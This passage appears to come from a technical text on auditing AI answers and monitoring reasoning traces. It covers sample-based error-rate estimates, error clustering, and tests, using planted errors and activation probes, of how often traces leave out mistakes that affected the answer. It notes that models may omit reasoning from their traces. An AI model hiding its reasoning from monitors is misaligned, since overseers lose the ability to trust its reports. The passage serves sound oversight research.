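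Estimating $h$ requires checking a random sample of the answers the model approved, as well as the flagged ones. If a sample of 300 approved answers contains no errors, the error rate among all approved answers is probably below 1% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). If the audit finds errors, sorting them by type can show whether they share a cause. Errors that cluster in one subject or one kind of step require a different checker, since the same model is likely to miss them again.

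Monitoring that relies on traces also requires testing how often a trace omits a mistake or correction that affected the answer. Researchers can plant errors in the trace and count how many recoveries go unmentioned, and they can use a probe to estimate roughly how often the model's activations indicate an error that its text doesn't. Developers would have to repeat this test with every new version of a model, since it may write down less of its reasoning than the last.
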